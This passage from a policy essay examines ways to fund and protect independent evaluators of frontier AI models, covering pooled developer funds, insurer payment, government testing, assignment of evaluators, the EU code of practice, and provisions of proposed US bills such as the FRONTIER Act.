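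### Pooled funds and payment by insurers

A common fund would break the direct link between a developer's payments and its evaluator. Under the proposal that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025, leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company by the article's estimate. Five developers would provide between $50 million and $250 million, compared with the $15 million that METR said it could use in 2026. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report attempted interference.

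This would remove each evaluator's dependence on fees from the company it examines, but the fund would have only a few contributors. If five developers contributed equally and voluntarily, any one of them could remove a fifth of the money by leaving, so the administrators would have a reason to choose evaluators whom no contributor strongly disliked. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum should start the fund, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so this would do little to reduce that concern. A compulsory levy would be better protected from this pressure, although the evaluators would then depend on whoever controlled it.

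The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for paying from a pool, but it tested pooled payment only in combination with other reforms. Rotating evaluators would also add start-up costs, as rotating auditors does.

Insurers, rather than developers, could pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention, and argue that insurers have a strong financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that denied the evaluator access, so this is one of the few payment schemes that would make evaluators less dependent on developers for access as well as for fees.

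Having insurers pay evaluators works only for losses that the insurers would have to cover. If a policy pays up to $500 million and an accident causes $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears 5% of the loss and has little reason to pay for an investigation of the rest. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues think that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might also want to keep a large developer as a customer, so the evaluator could come to depend on a company that has its own reason to please the developer.

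Other possible payers include businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. In January 2026, they called for research on the options and for progress towards adopting one by the end of the year.

### Government evaluators and assignment

There are only about five frontier developers, so a government could do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry. Thurnherr and colleagues see similar advantages in having public bodies design the tests, especially tests that require secret information, but note that this uses a lot of public resources and does little to develop outside expertise.

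A public evaluator does not need developers' fees, and a law can give it access, but it depends on its budget and on the current government. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework in which the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government could therefore weaken the evaluations by cutting CAISI's staff, without changing any rules.

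Public ownership also does not guarantee independence from the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations are not independent of industry influence, and that the public needs researchers who look beyond national security. A government that wants its country's developers to win a technological race has a further reason to be lenient. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private evaluators on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet and that researchers will have to keep rebuilding them as models improve.

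A government could leave the work to private evaluators but assign them to developers, as Gujarat does with pollution auditors. If developers also could not dismiss their evaluators, honest reporting would be in an evaluator's financial interest even if it had only five clients, or two. This arrangement follows the economic argument more closely than a fee limit does. But few organisations are qualified. A draw among three evaluators would leave a developer without much uncertainty about which one it would get, and the official who decided which three were eligible would have considerable power over all of them.

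### What the law would change

If the law requires evaluation, a developer can't refuse to be evaluated. If it also gives evaluators rights of access and publication, the developer can't bargain by withholding permission, at least during the evaluation. The developer's remaining leverage depends largely on who chooses the evaluator.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers as notable non-signatories.

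According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They propose three levels, from questioning the model with minimal background information to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. Until someone defines "appropriate", evaluators still have to negotiate their access, and a developer can offer the minimum to an evaluator it finds troublesome. The qualification about finding evaluators may also give developers a way out while so few evaluators exist.

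The most detailed US text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and one of its sponsors has since revised it. The July version would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety rules. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether those rules were adequate.

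Several provisions would strengthen the verifier's position:

- **Access:** a developer that withheld necessary records, staff or systems from its verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.
- **Publication:** the verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.
- **Redactions:** officials could see the full report and the supporting material, so the developer and its verifier would no longer be the only ones able to check the conclusions.
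- **Licensing:** the government would have to withdraw the licence of a verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry.

The developer would still choose its auditor and verifier. The bill prohibits payment that depends on an audit's results, but a developer could hire a different auditor for the next audit. The bill also bars an audit if either side has a "financial interest" in the other. Its definitions do not include that term, so it is unclear whether the bill would allow an auditor that was also one of the developer's largest customers.

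A verifier could also lose its licence if it approved models whose safeguards proved inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. In the five-client example, losing the licence made the expected losses from honesty and leniency equal, so even a slightly higher chance of exposure would make the expected loss from leniency larger. But the exception gives a verifier reason to protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, similar to the disclaimer effect Aobdia suspected in auditing. Readers would then struggle to tell which warnings were serious.

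The same text would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade small organisations to assess dangerous systems. But with little threat of lawsuits, a verifier's honesty would depend heavily on the official who grants licences. The bill provides one check, a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

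The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements on developers, and it targeted existing laws in California, New York and Illinois (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would not override stronger state laws. A state could therefore keep a stricter test of an auditor's financial independence. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models.

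The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A power to block models would make a favourable evaluation more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to pressure evaluators. Evaluators would need stronger protections as their reports became more consequential.

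Developers may have to hire outside safety auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to do so. A sudden rise in demand should improve the bargaining position of the few established evaluators, but it could also attract new ones willing to accept worse terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more evaluations than the field can supply encourages evaluators to cut corners.
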